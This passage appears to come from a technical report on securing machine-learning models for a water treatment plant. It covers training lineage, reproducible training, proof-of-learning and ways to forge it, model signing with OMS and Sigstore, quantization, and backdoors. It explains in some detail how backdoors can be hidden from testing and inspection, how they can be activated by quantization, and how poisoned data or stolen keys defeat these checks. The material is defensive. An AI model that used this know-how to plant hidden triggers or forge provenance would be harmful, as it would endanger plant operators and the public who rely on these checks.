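### Tracing a model backwards and forwards

Lineage is the graph that links models to what engineers made them from. A backward query traces a model to what went into it, and a forward query traces a dataset, a sensor or a piece of code to what came out of it.

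Suppose the turbidimeter was badly calibrated throughout March. The waterworks trained model 4 on an export that ended the previous December, and trained model 5 and an anomaly detector on a later export that included March. Model 6 started from model 5's weights and continued training on data from the summer. A forward query from the sensor and the month returns the later export, model 5, the detector and, through model 5, model 6. An engineer who checked only model 6's training dates would wrongly clear it.

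Model 4 was not trained on data from March, but it was running that month and calculated doses from the wrong readings. Engineers would find those doses in the inference log. The second export also contains them, so model 5 may have been trained on bad doses as well as bad readings.

The query works only if the graph is detailed enough. If the catalogue lists the second export simply as "historian data", nobody can find it by searching for a sensor and a month. Each dataset's entry should list its sensors, its dates and the script that made it.

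Missing links are harder to notice in a forward query than in a backward one. If somebody copied the export to a laptop and trained a model there, a backward query from that model would stop at an unexplained file, and the engineer would see the gap. A forward query from the sensor would omit that model, and nothing in the results would show that they were incomplete. Before relying on a forward query, the plant should run a backward query from every model in service and confirm that each query reaches the original data.

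Fermilab's plan shows how much record-keeping this takes at a large site. The laboratory's control system manages more than 500,000 devices, setpoints and readings, and staff can reach 30,000 of them only through equipment introduced over 50 years ago. The site also has at least five methods of timestamping readings, which makes it hard to line up data from different devices.

Miceli and colleagues propose linked registries. The first, a catalogue, gives every dataset a permanent identifier and records how it was made and which parent datasets it came from. Staff cannot edit those fields. They can edit others, such as the owner, and the catalogue logs the change. A second registry links each training experiment to its dataset, code, software environment and test results. A third holds the deployment package: the script that fetches and transforms live data, the model, the scripts that deliver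 its output and monitor it, and the environments they need. Together, the registries cover most of the table above. Following their links in reverse would answer the forward question.

To limit storage growth, the plan also provides for removing obsolete data in stages while keeping datasets that operating models still need. Once staff delete a dataset, its catalogue entry can still show which models used it, but nobody can retrain them from it. Fermilab has not yet shown how well the registries work in daily use.

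AI4EOSC, a European research computing platform already in use, builds lineage graphs in PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance (Heredia, López García and colleagues, *AI4EOSC*, 2025). In the paper's example, a developer commits new code, which triggers a numbered build, and a training run logs its results and produces a versioned artefact. The graph connects all of these. The platform gathers records that its tools already produce, so nobody has to modify the tools, but it gets only the details they provide. At a plant, such a system would probably capture the code and the training run but miss the calibration log, unless somebody connected it.

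*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool that runs the training job itself and records signed hashes of the dataset, the model and its test results. Someone who later receives the dataset can check whether it matches the recorded hash. This makes the answer to a backward query (which data trained this model) harder to falsify, but a forward query (which models used this data) still needs a catalogue of every model that used the data.

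### Three meanings of "reproducible"

With complete lineage, engineers should be able to repeat the training. People who call training reproducible can mean any of three results.

In the strictest sense, a model has been rebuilt if the second training run produces a weights file with the same bytes, and so the same hash, as the first. A looser sense requires the same behaviour within a tolerance. At the waterworks, this might mean that the old and new models give doses within 0.5 milligrams per litre of each other on every row of a fixed test set. The loosest sense requires only the same conclusion, for example that the retrained model also passes the acceptance test.

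If two models' files are identical byte for byte, an investigator can rule out a hidden change to the weights. The doses matter more for safe operation, and two models with different weights can give nearly the same doses. A matching test result is the weakest evidence, since two models can both pass a test and still disagree in conditions it barely covers.

The tolerance should apply to individual rows, or at least to separate conditions such as storms. Suppose two models agree except during the 50 hours of storm in the two-year table, when their doses differ by 10 milligrams per litre. Averaged over all 1.05 million rows, the difference is about 0.03 milligrams per litre, which looks negligible. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes the same risk when models are trained on different types of graphics processor (GPU),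 because the models can be about equally accurate overall yet make very different predictions.

### Why two runs give different bytes

Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The common double-precision format has 53 binary digits, enough for about 16 decimal digits. Around 10^16, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16. As a result, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. In ordinary arithmetic, the order of these steps would not matter and both would equal 1.

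Training adds up long lists of numbers, which a GPU divides among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU have different numbers of computing units and divide the work differently, so they add the numbers in a different order. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order. A different order changes the result only slightly, but every training step starts from the result of the step before, so the weights from two training runs drift apart.

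Random choices during training can also make a rebuilt model differ from the original. A training program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Engineers can repeat these choices by storing the seed, the number that determines the sequence the program's random number generator produces. However, Srivastava and colleagues found that one standard random function gave different results for long inputs even with the same seed, and they had to write a replacement for the part of the program that used it.

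They also trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and settings for deterministic operation. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results, but runs on different types did not. The plant must therefore record the GPU type as well as the seed and software. This is a problem for equipment that stays in service for 15 years, because the type of GPU that trained the first model may be impossible to obtain by then.

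#### What determinism costs

Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from different GPUs by calculating in a more precise number format and rounding after each layer of the model. Rounding removes most of the differences because they start in the last digits. Rounding fails when a result lies almost exactly between two rounded values, because one GPU may round up and the other down. Whoever trains the model first therefore logs the direction of rounding in such cases, and anyone repeating the run follows the log.

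This gave identical weights on all three GPU types for both an image model with 23 million weights and a small language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the original trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the person repeating it. The log took up about 20 megabytes per training step for the language model and 96 for the image model. The image model's full log, for 100 passes through 50,000 pictures, came to about 7.5 terabytes. Almost all of it was unnecessary, because the person repeating the training needed only about 25 of the logged decisions per step, but nobody could predict which ones.

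The waterworks could probably avoid most of this overhead. A model with 20 inputs may be small enough to train on a single ordinary processor that adds the numbers in a fixed order. Training would be slower than on a GPU, but the plant trains a model only occasionally.

### Checking someone else's training run

Suppose the waterworks buys its model from a vendor, who says it was trained on the two-year table using an agreed procedure. If the vendor hands over the code, settings and seed, the plant can repeat the training and compare the results. Repeating the training takes too much computation for very large models, so researchers have looked for checks that need less.

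*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for settling disputes over who trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the data. A verifier chooses some of the intervals, repeats the training steps from the saved weights at the start of each, and compares the result with the saved weights at the end. Because of hardware noise, the verifier has to accept any result within a set distance of the saved weights. To reduce the work, the verifier can check only the intervals where the weights changed most, on the theory that a forger would need large jumps.

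#### Forgeries within the tolerance

Forgers can exploit that allowance for noise. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which a forger who has stolen the final weights invents a training history for them. Suppose the invented starting point is 10 units from the final weights and the verifier tolerates an error of 0.1. The forger places 200 false checkpoints along a straight line between the two, each 0.05 from the next, and alters the training data so that honest training on it would barely move the weights. When the verifier repeats the training for an interval, the weights end up about 0.05 from the next checkpoint, so the interval passes.

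Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack works only if the verifier chooses loose settings. It failed on one set of images when they made the intervals and the tolerance ten times smaller. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. They also showed that a forger who knows the verifier will check the largest changes can steer the checks towards harmless ones. They believe nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works, including how noise affects the weights and whether someone who has the final weights could find a way to reach them with less computation.

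*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) responds by assuming a rational attacker who wants to save money. It also builds the trainer's identity into the random seed so that a thief cannot present a stolen training history as their own. The assumption about money may suit a market for computing power, but it is less reassuring for a waterworks, where an attacker may be willing to spend more than honest training would cost.

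#### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The verifier should, with high probability, accept an honest account of the data and reject a false one, even if the forger uses more computing power than the original training did.

Their first tool removes the forger's freedom to choose a convenient starting point or order of data. The trainer must calculate the seed from the dataset itself:

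s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a number that the trainer may choose. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one data point gives a completely different seed, so a forger cannot adjust the data to steer the final weights without also changing the initial weights and the data order.

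The second tool uses the fact that a model briefly does better on data it has just been trained on. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a sample of the data supposedly used just before it. False checkpoints on a straight line do not show this improvement. With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier then repeats the training for any suspicious-looking interval.

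These tests caught the known attacks in trials on language models, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could still secretly add a modest amount of data in a few intervals, or insert a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular input). This matters for a plant because Ozbek and colleagues found that a little contamination can badly weaken an anomaly detector. The memory test may also work less well on sensor data, because one minute's readings closely resemble the next, and the test could wrongly indicate that a model was trained on minutes that were never in its training set. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance (2024)* adds that the researchers tested their defences only against single attacks, not combinations.

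#### Repeating the whole run

The method of Srivastava and colleagues leaves far less room for forgery because repeating the training honestly gives exactly the same weights. The trainer and an auditor each hash their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the checkpoint halfway through, then keep halving the range that contains the first difference. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the first one that differs. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

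The auditor must pay for a full training run and see the data and weights, and at least one auditor must be honest. A dishonest trainer could still influence the result slightly by choosing which way to round in close cases, but only among models trained with the agreed data and settings. These conditions are quite easy to meet for the waterworks, since the model is small and the plant owns the data.

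### Proofs of training in 2025 and 2026

A zero-knowledge proof would let the vendor keep its method secret. It shows mathematically that a calculation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs (2025)* uses these proofs for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and requires the trainer to commit to the data in advance.

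Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) reported that, for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would need between one and a half and three days of proving.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a model's score on test data because they consider proof of the full training process too computationally demanding for large models. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test data, then proves the model's score on that data. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation that they measured took 131 seconds. The proof does not show which data the model was trained on. The useful part is committing to the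 model before choosing the test data. A plant that has the model on its own server can do this without a cryptographic proof by storing the model's hash before choosing the test rows.

Full proofs are more promising for small models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that proves a decision tree met fairness constraints in training while keeping the tree and the data private. An earlier system, which Srivastava and colleagues used for comparison, took 72 seconds, excluding preparatory work, to train and prove one pass of logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Its dataset had about 262,000 rows with 1,024 inputs each. That is more than ten times as many values as the waterworks' table, so a proof for a similarly simple dosing model may be practical, though one for a neural network would be harder.

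*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a method that brings checks on large models closer to ordinary use. At every training step, it records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data in a signed chain. Software on the trainer's machine then repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long with these checks. In tests, the method almost always detected data being added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

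Changes to only a few steps are harder to catch this way. If each step has a 1% chance of being repeated, the chance that none of k altered steps is repeated is 0.99^k, which is about 90% for ten altered steps and less than 1% for 500. The fingerprints make it harder to swap the weights between steps, but they do not show whether a step used the data the trainer declared.

The scheme also depends on a sealed program that signs the records. This program runs on the computer of the trainer it is meant to check. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify it, which they call an engineering assumption. A cryptographic replacement exists but would be slower. Another option is to use specialised processors that isolate a program from the machine's owner, but buyers then have to trust the manufacturer.

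### What a successful rerun leaves open

A vendor could train 100 models with different seeds and deliver the one that happened to score best on the test. The plant could reproduce that run exactly without learning of the other 99. Even the seed formula from Choi and colleagues includes a number the trainer may choose, so that honest teams can run several experiments. The plant can limit this kind of selection by agreeing on the number in advance or by testing the model on data the vendor has never had.

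Poisoned data are a more serious problem. If an intruder lowers the stored doses for the 3,000 storm minutes in the historian before anyone signs the export, the vendor can train honestly on the signed file and still produce a model that gives too little coagulant in storms. An auditor who repeats the run would get the same model, byte for byte, and a zero-knowledge proof of the training would be valid. The retrained model would also pass the acceptance test again if the test rows came from the same export. Finding the fault would require an outside check, such as the mass balance on the coagulant tank.

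## Proving that the model in the plant is the one that was approved

Suppose the waterworks has tested and approved model 5. The files must still be copied from the training computer to the plant server, perhaps on a memory stick, and may then stay there for years. Anyone with access to them at any point, including staff, could replace them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the case of an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who sabotaged its internal models. A digital signature on the files would reveal a replacement unless the attacker also had the signer's private key.

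### Signing a model step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models, known as OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that treats all the files of a model as one unit. Signing and checking take four steps:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder. At the waterworks these would include the weights, the scaling constants, the map from sensors to inputs and the configuration.
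2. The tool lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the plant server checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected signer. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives the example of signing a language model and then deleting its configuration file. Verification fails, although the weights have not changed. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because someone could combine the weights of one version with the scaling constants of another and every signature would still be valid. At the waterworks, such a mix could cause the drop from 31.7 to 26.8 milligrams per litre in the earlier scaling example.

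The check would probably take well under a second for a small model, such as a dosing model with 20 inputs. Gan and Ghodsi report that a language model with 1.6 billion weights takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. They developed a faster method for GPUs because they want users to check a model every time they load it.

A vendor's signature shows who issued a model's files, but not that the plant approved them. A model the plant has retired still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) calls this a rollback attack and recommends checking the model's name and version as well as the signer.

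The plant can add its own signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), provides for signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. After the acceptance test, an engineer at the waterworks could sign an approval containing the manifest's hash, the site, the date, the test result and a sequence number. The server would load only the model identified in the latest approval, and would reject any approval with a lower sequence number than the last one it accepted.

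### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

The traditional way to sign is to create a pair of keys once and use the private key for years. The plant needs only the public key, or a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a particular organisation, so this method suits an isolated network. But a thief who copies the private key can sign models until somebody notices, and the owner must then tell every plant to stop trusting the key. Certificates also expire, and according to Sigstore, an open-source signing project, owners must re-sign everything before that happens. A model on equipment with a 15-year life might need several new signatures even if it never changes.

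Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. An engineer logs in with an ordinary company account, or an automated training job identifies itself in a similar way. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log, whose entries cannot be changed, records the signature and the time. Anyone can later check that the signer used the certificate before it expired.

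Sigstore's certificates are short-lived, so there is no old key to steal, but the signer's account now needs the same protection that the key did. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that someone logged in under that identity at that time, but that person may have taken over the account. An intruder who controlled the certificate authority could sign as anyone. The log would contain the false signatures, but someone would have to monitor it to notice them. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access, which defeated the purpose of short-lived certificates.

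The public log also shows when an organisation signs its models and under which identity. A waterworks may not want to publish its release dates or an engineer's email address. A company can run a private Sigstore service instead, but must then secure it. For a plant that releases a few models a year, a conventional signing key in a hardware device is probably simpler, as long as the plant guards the device.

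### What an isolated plant must carry in

To check a model signed with a conventional key, the plant needs the checking program, the model, the signature file and the signer's public key or certificate. Sigstore requires a little more. GitHub, which uses Sigstore for records of software builds, lists the program, the artefact, a bundle and a trusted-root file in its instructions for offline checking. The bundle contains the signature and supporting evidence, including the certificate, and the trusted-root file contains the keys for checking that evidence.

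The trusted-root file has no expiry date. Signatures made before the file was created will keep passing. Newer ones will pass until Sigstore replaces its keys, which typically happens a few times a year. The file will not show any keys that Sigstore has revoked since it was created. Red Hat therefore tells users of its own Sigstore product to copy in a new archive of trusted keys whenever the keys change, and to verify the archive's hash before opening it.

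Sources disagree about whether Sigstore's short-lived certificates work offline. Kliukovkin writes that isolated systems must use conventional keys or certificates, because short-lived ones require access to the public log. A contributor to *Pre-PEP discussion*, a thread among Python developers, reports that Sigstore's Python library makes no online lookups by default when the signature comes as a bundle. The model-signing tool uses that library, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains how to load trusted keys from a file. Offline checking should therefore work, but a plant should test it with the network cable unplugged before relying on it.

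The plant also needs a list of permitted signers and withdrawn versions, because cryptography alone cannot determine either. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends checking the hash of the verification tool, since a tampered tool could accept any model. Mikhalev's *AI-BOM at Admission* (2026) describes moving everything across an air gap as one signed file, which makes it harder to combine a new model with an outdated list.

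### Build attestations and bills of materials

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact. The OMS manifest uses in-toto, a widely used format for such statements. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for securing software builds, and its provenance statements describe how a file was built.

*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that when a public software registry signs whatever its users upload, a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one. SLSA provenance adds a statement naming the source code, the exact revision and the automated process that built the release, so a file built on a thief's laptop would lack the expected statement. An attacker who takes over the build process can still produce a malicious release with valid provenance.

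A bill of materials for AI lists the datasets, earlier models and software libraries behind a model, and can include licences. If researchers find a flaw in a library, the plant can search its bills of materials for the models that depend on it. Software can also enforce rules based on the list. Mikhalev describes a group of servers that rejected a correctly signed model because of the licence in its bill of materials.

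Developers can put all of these into the same format, as ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, points out. For model 5, the statements might be:

| Statement | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | The vendor's key signed these files | How the vendor made them |
| Build attestation | The vendor's training system made these weights from the signed export and this revision of the code | Whether the export was accurate and the training system secure |
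| Bill of materials | The model uses these datasets and libraries | Whether the list is complete |
| Plant approval | The plant's engineer accepted this manifest for this site | Whether the tests covered the conditions to come |

### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, which automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity and displayed the result of verifying the signature.

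Checking is less advanced. NVIDIA and IBM publish commands for checking models, but these protect a plant only if someone runs them. In July 2026, Kliukovkin reported that enforcement when models are served "remains manual". The study concerns KServe, which runs models on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. Kubernetes administrators can require valid signatures on the program packages they run, but KServe usually downloads the model later from ordinary storage, without checking it. An add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat also ships, verifies models, but only in deployments that somebody has labelled for checking.

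Kliukovkin has proposed a fix to KServe, and so has some interest in presenting the gap as serious. With the fix, KServe would check the model during the download and refuse to start it if the check failed for any reason. A missing signature has to count as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. In tests with 140 gigabytes of data, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing afterwards added 53%.

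These results come from cloud software. No one appears to have published a count of industrial plants that verify their models, but few probably do, given the weak security of most field protocols.

Refusing to start a model is also harder to accept in a plant than in a data centre. If the waterworks server restarts at night and finds a damaged signature file, the incoming river water still needs dosing. The safest arrangement is for the server to refuse the unverified model and let the fallback controller set the dose. When engineers install an update, the server should verify the new version before stopping the old one. Kliukovkin's design also has a mode that raises a warning and starts the model anyway. This might help during a trial period, but it would not stop an attacker.

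A check at startup cannot detect changes made afterwards. CoSAI recommends checking immediately before the software loads the model into memory, which shortens the time in which someone could swap the model but does not eliminate it. Somebody with full control of the server could still alter the model in memory or replace the program that does the checking. Special hardware might eventually help. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one proposal, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

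### The conversion gap

Developers often convert a model before using it, for example to fit it on a smaller computer. Even a legitimate conversion changes the file's bytes, so the original signature no longer matches. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation needs new hashes and a new signature, and CoSAI gives the same advice. The new signature shows who issued the converted file, but not that the file came from the approved model.

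Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often an outsider could check that link. They studied quantized language models, whose weights have been rounded to take up less space, for instance about four bits each instead of 16. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories in the GGUF format on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no model file, leaving 198. To pass, a repository had to make the original weights and any calibration data available, and record the converter's version and build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor.

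None of the 198 passed. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Nineteen of the model descriptions named the converter's release, but none named the compiler or its relevant settings. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories. The failures therefore reflect missing records, and it might still be possible to rebuild some of the files.

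#### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all from one publisher. They reproduced one using only the information in the descriptions. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most servers, and five matched on Arm processors.

One missing setting was the number format the publisher chose for each part of the model. The file listed these formats, but the description gave only one label for the whole file. The other missing setting was whether the converter combined multiplication and addition into one operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it combines the steps and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. The converter uses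 such calculations to choose how to round whole blocks of weights, so a tiny difference can change many stored values.

The file that failed on both processor types came from an older converter release that had adapted to the publisher's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one. The other two failures on Arm were harmless because the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros.

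Some converters first run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to estimate which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai repeated this step for one model with the same text, none of the 186 sets of estimates exactly matched the published ones. The estimates typically differed by about 0.005%, yet using the new ones changed 141 of the converted model's 335 parts. The publisher therefore has to supply the original estimates and sign their hash.

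#### Why close is not good enough

A verifier might accept a rebuilt file that differs slightly from the published one. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would allow. In a model with 1.1 billion rounded weights, an attacker could make up to about two million small, evenly scattered changes that the verifier could not distinguish from normal variation between computers.

Slightly altering the numbers that represent one word made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistical tests detected the change. The paper therefore recommends exact rebuilding. Turning off the combined multiply-and-add operation gave identical files on both processor types in the main test, with no measurable loss of quality, but the converter did not turn it off by default in September 2026.

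Liu and Tsai also propose that whoever converts a model sign a list of everything that went into the conversion. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal for an internet standard, already links the hashes of the original model, the converted file and the conversion tool. Liu and Tsai object that the tool's hash identifies the program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one on a different computer. Under Sharif's proposal, verifiers also check that the rounding errors in each layer are within limits, but a small, targeted change to the model could pass this check.

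#### Small industrial models

These findings apply to a dosing model only by inference, because there seems to be no similar survey of models converted for controllers and other small edge devices. The rounding problem could affect those models too, because it comes from ordinary computer arithmetic. But a plant can convert a small model on its own computer and record every setting, which users of a downloaded language model cannot do.

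Calibration may matter more at a plant. Some converters for small devices use sample data to decide what range of values the model must handle. Suppose the waterworks supplies data from a calm month in which turbidity never exceeds 60 NTU. The converted model may then treat any higher reading as 60. By the earlier formula, water at 90 NTU should get 57.3 milligrams per litre, but the converted model would give 41.3. The original model would still pass every test, and the converted file could have a valid signature.

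*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor that takes effect only when a model is converted for small devices. The backdoor had no effect in the original image classifiers, some of which were for traffic signs. It became active after standard conversion to 8-bit numbers with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for phones and small devices. The converted models then gave the attacker's chosen answer almost every time the trigger appeared. The conversion process had not been tampered with, so an exact rebuild would have reproduced the backdoor.

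The waterworks should therefore run its acceptance test on the converted file. It can also compare the doses from the original and converted models for every row of the two-year table, including the storms, using the tolerance of 0.5 milligrams per litre suggested earlier. The comparison would catch the calibration error above but probably miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the table.

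### Files around the weights

Signing only the weights leaves the other parts of a version unprotected, such as the scaling constants and the map from sensors to inputs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) finds that the scripts and configuration files around a language model can alter what users receive without changing the weights.

OMS can cover these files only if they are in the signed folder, so the controller's dose limits and the sensors' scale settings need their own checks. The verification tool can also skip named files. IBM's instructions reasonably use this option for two items that belong to the version-control system, but a careless exclusion could leave the scaling constants unchecked. The plant should therefore treat the list of exclusions as part of the approval.

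Some settings have to change while the model is in service. If operators adjust an alarm threshold every week and the threshold is in the signed folder, each adjustment will make the next check fail, and somebody may eventually turn the check off. It would be better to keep such settings in a separate file, restrict them to an approved range, and log every change.

### A correctly signed model with a hidden backdoor

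Suppose someone at the vendor hides a backdoor in model 5 before the vendor signs it. The model doses normally until the 20 inputs form a secret pattern, and then it sends the lowest dose the controller allows. The signature is valid and the files match the approval. Rebuilding the converted file does not reveal the backdoor either, and Liu and Tsai state that their method does not detect malicious source models.

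Even thorough testing can miss a backdoor in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that nobody with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing at whether a model contains one.

#### Hiding from tests

Their first method works with any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature on that message, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. To find an input on which the clean and backdoored models disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible. Model signing relies on the same assumption, so a plant operator who trusts signatures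 has little reason to doubt this part of the proof.

The guarantee applies only to testers who send inputs and look at the outputs. Someone who could read the model's code or structure might notice the signature check. The trigger must also fit in the model's input. A common type of signature takes up 512 bits, while 20 readings from 12-bit sensors hold only 240. A model that accepts 20 numbers of 64 bits each has enough room, but the attacker must be able to send it exact values. That would require control of the data network, because changing the water in a pipe cannot produce sensor readings precise enough to encode a signature.

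This offers plant operators little reassurance, because a cruder backdoor, triggered by an unusual combination of pH, temperature and flow, could also escape a test that did not include that combination.

#### Hiding from inspection

The second method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It works on a narrower group of models, including those with random Fourier features. These models pass their inputs through many randomly chosen waves and learn from the results. An honest trainer draws the waves' directions from a bell-shaped distribution. The attacker uses a distribution that looks the same but has a regular spacing along one secret direction. Moving any input slightly in that direction shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses the model's answer.

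The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find the secret direction, a problem closely related to the ones behind several encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also gave a version for a simple type of neural network, under a different assumption. They did not prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in every neural network, and their results concern classifiers, whereas the dosing model produces a number.

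Repeating the training could detect the second method where inspection fails. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor who reran the training with an agreed seed and a standard random number generator would get different weights from the attacker's. This is a strong reason for a plant to insist on exactly repeatable training, though rerunning it would not expose a backdoor that came from poisoned training data.

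#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. To get the answer for an input that an attacker may have chosen, the user sends the model other, random inputs and works out the answer from those responses, without relying on the model's response to the original input.

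In a simplified example with the dosing formula, the correct dose at 42 NTU is 31.7 milligrams per litre, but a trigger hidden in the readings makes the model output 10. The software instead runs the model at 36 and 48 NTU, which gives 28.5 and 34.9, and averages the two to get 31.7. It picks these inputs at random, so the attacker cannot predict them, and a trigger that works on only a small share of inputs is unlikely to affect them. The software can repeat the process with other random inputs and discard outliers.

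The method needs no access to the weights, and when a small model sets one dose a minute, there is ample time for the extra calculations. But the proofs require the true relationship between inputs and answers to have a simple form, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Averaging the doses on either side of 42 NTU works because the example formula is a straight line. If the river needed a sharply higher dose above 45 NTU, the average would be wrong even for a model nobody had tampered with. Plant staff would have to know a lot about coagulation to judge whether the method was safe, and with that knowledge they could also build a simple formula to check the model's doses.

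The 2022 paper suggests a related defence that adds random noise to the inputs so that a small, precise change no longer controls the output. It also depends on the correct answer varying smoothly, and it protects only against changes up to a certain size.

The controller enforces its dose limits whatever the model contains. A fixed minimum has to be low enough for clear water, so it would let a backdoored model give far too little coagulant in a storm. A minimum that rises with turbidity would limit how far the model could underdose, provided the controller reads turbidity from a sensor that the attacker cannot falsify.

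## Keys, passwords and tokens used by the model pipeline

A model signature can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret, and the pipeline at the waterworks depends on several other secrets. A secret is data that gives access to whoever presents it. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) lists passwords, encryption keys and tokens as examples. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password.

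Suppose the waterworks rents a cloud computer for training and keeps its models in a registry, a catalogue from which engineers fetch approved versions. The pipeline then holds at least five secrets:

| Secret | Normal use | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Historian login | Export readings for training | Read the plant's operating data and, if the login can also write, change stored readings and doses before the next training run |
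| Registry token | Upload and fetch model versions | Copy the model and, if the token can also write, replace a version |
| Cloud training key | Start training jobs and store their data | Copy the training table, or alter the training code to plant a backdoor before anyone signs the model |
| Signing key | Sign approved models | Make any model pass the server's signature check |
| Private key for the link to the controller | Prove to the controller that a dose comes from the model server | Send false doses without touching the model |

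The link to the controller also uses a certificate, but certificates are public and only the matching private key is secret.

Even read-only access is risky. CISA and its partners warned in December 2025 that attackers could use an AI system's central store of operating data to plan a more targeted attack on the process. A thief who stole both a registry token and a signing key could replace the model, using the token to put a false one on the server and the key to get it past the signature check. Neither credential would be enough alone. Attackers have used stolen signing credentials before, notably in Stuxnet.

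The key for the controller link allows the most direct attack, in which an attacker sends false doses to the controller. The inference log would still show the doses that the model calculated. Only the controller's own limits would restrict the false doses.

### Leaks from code and logs

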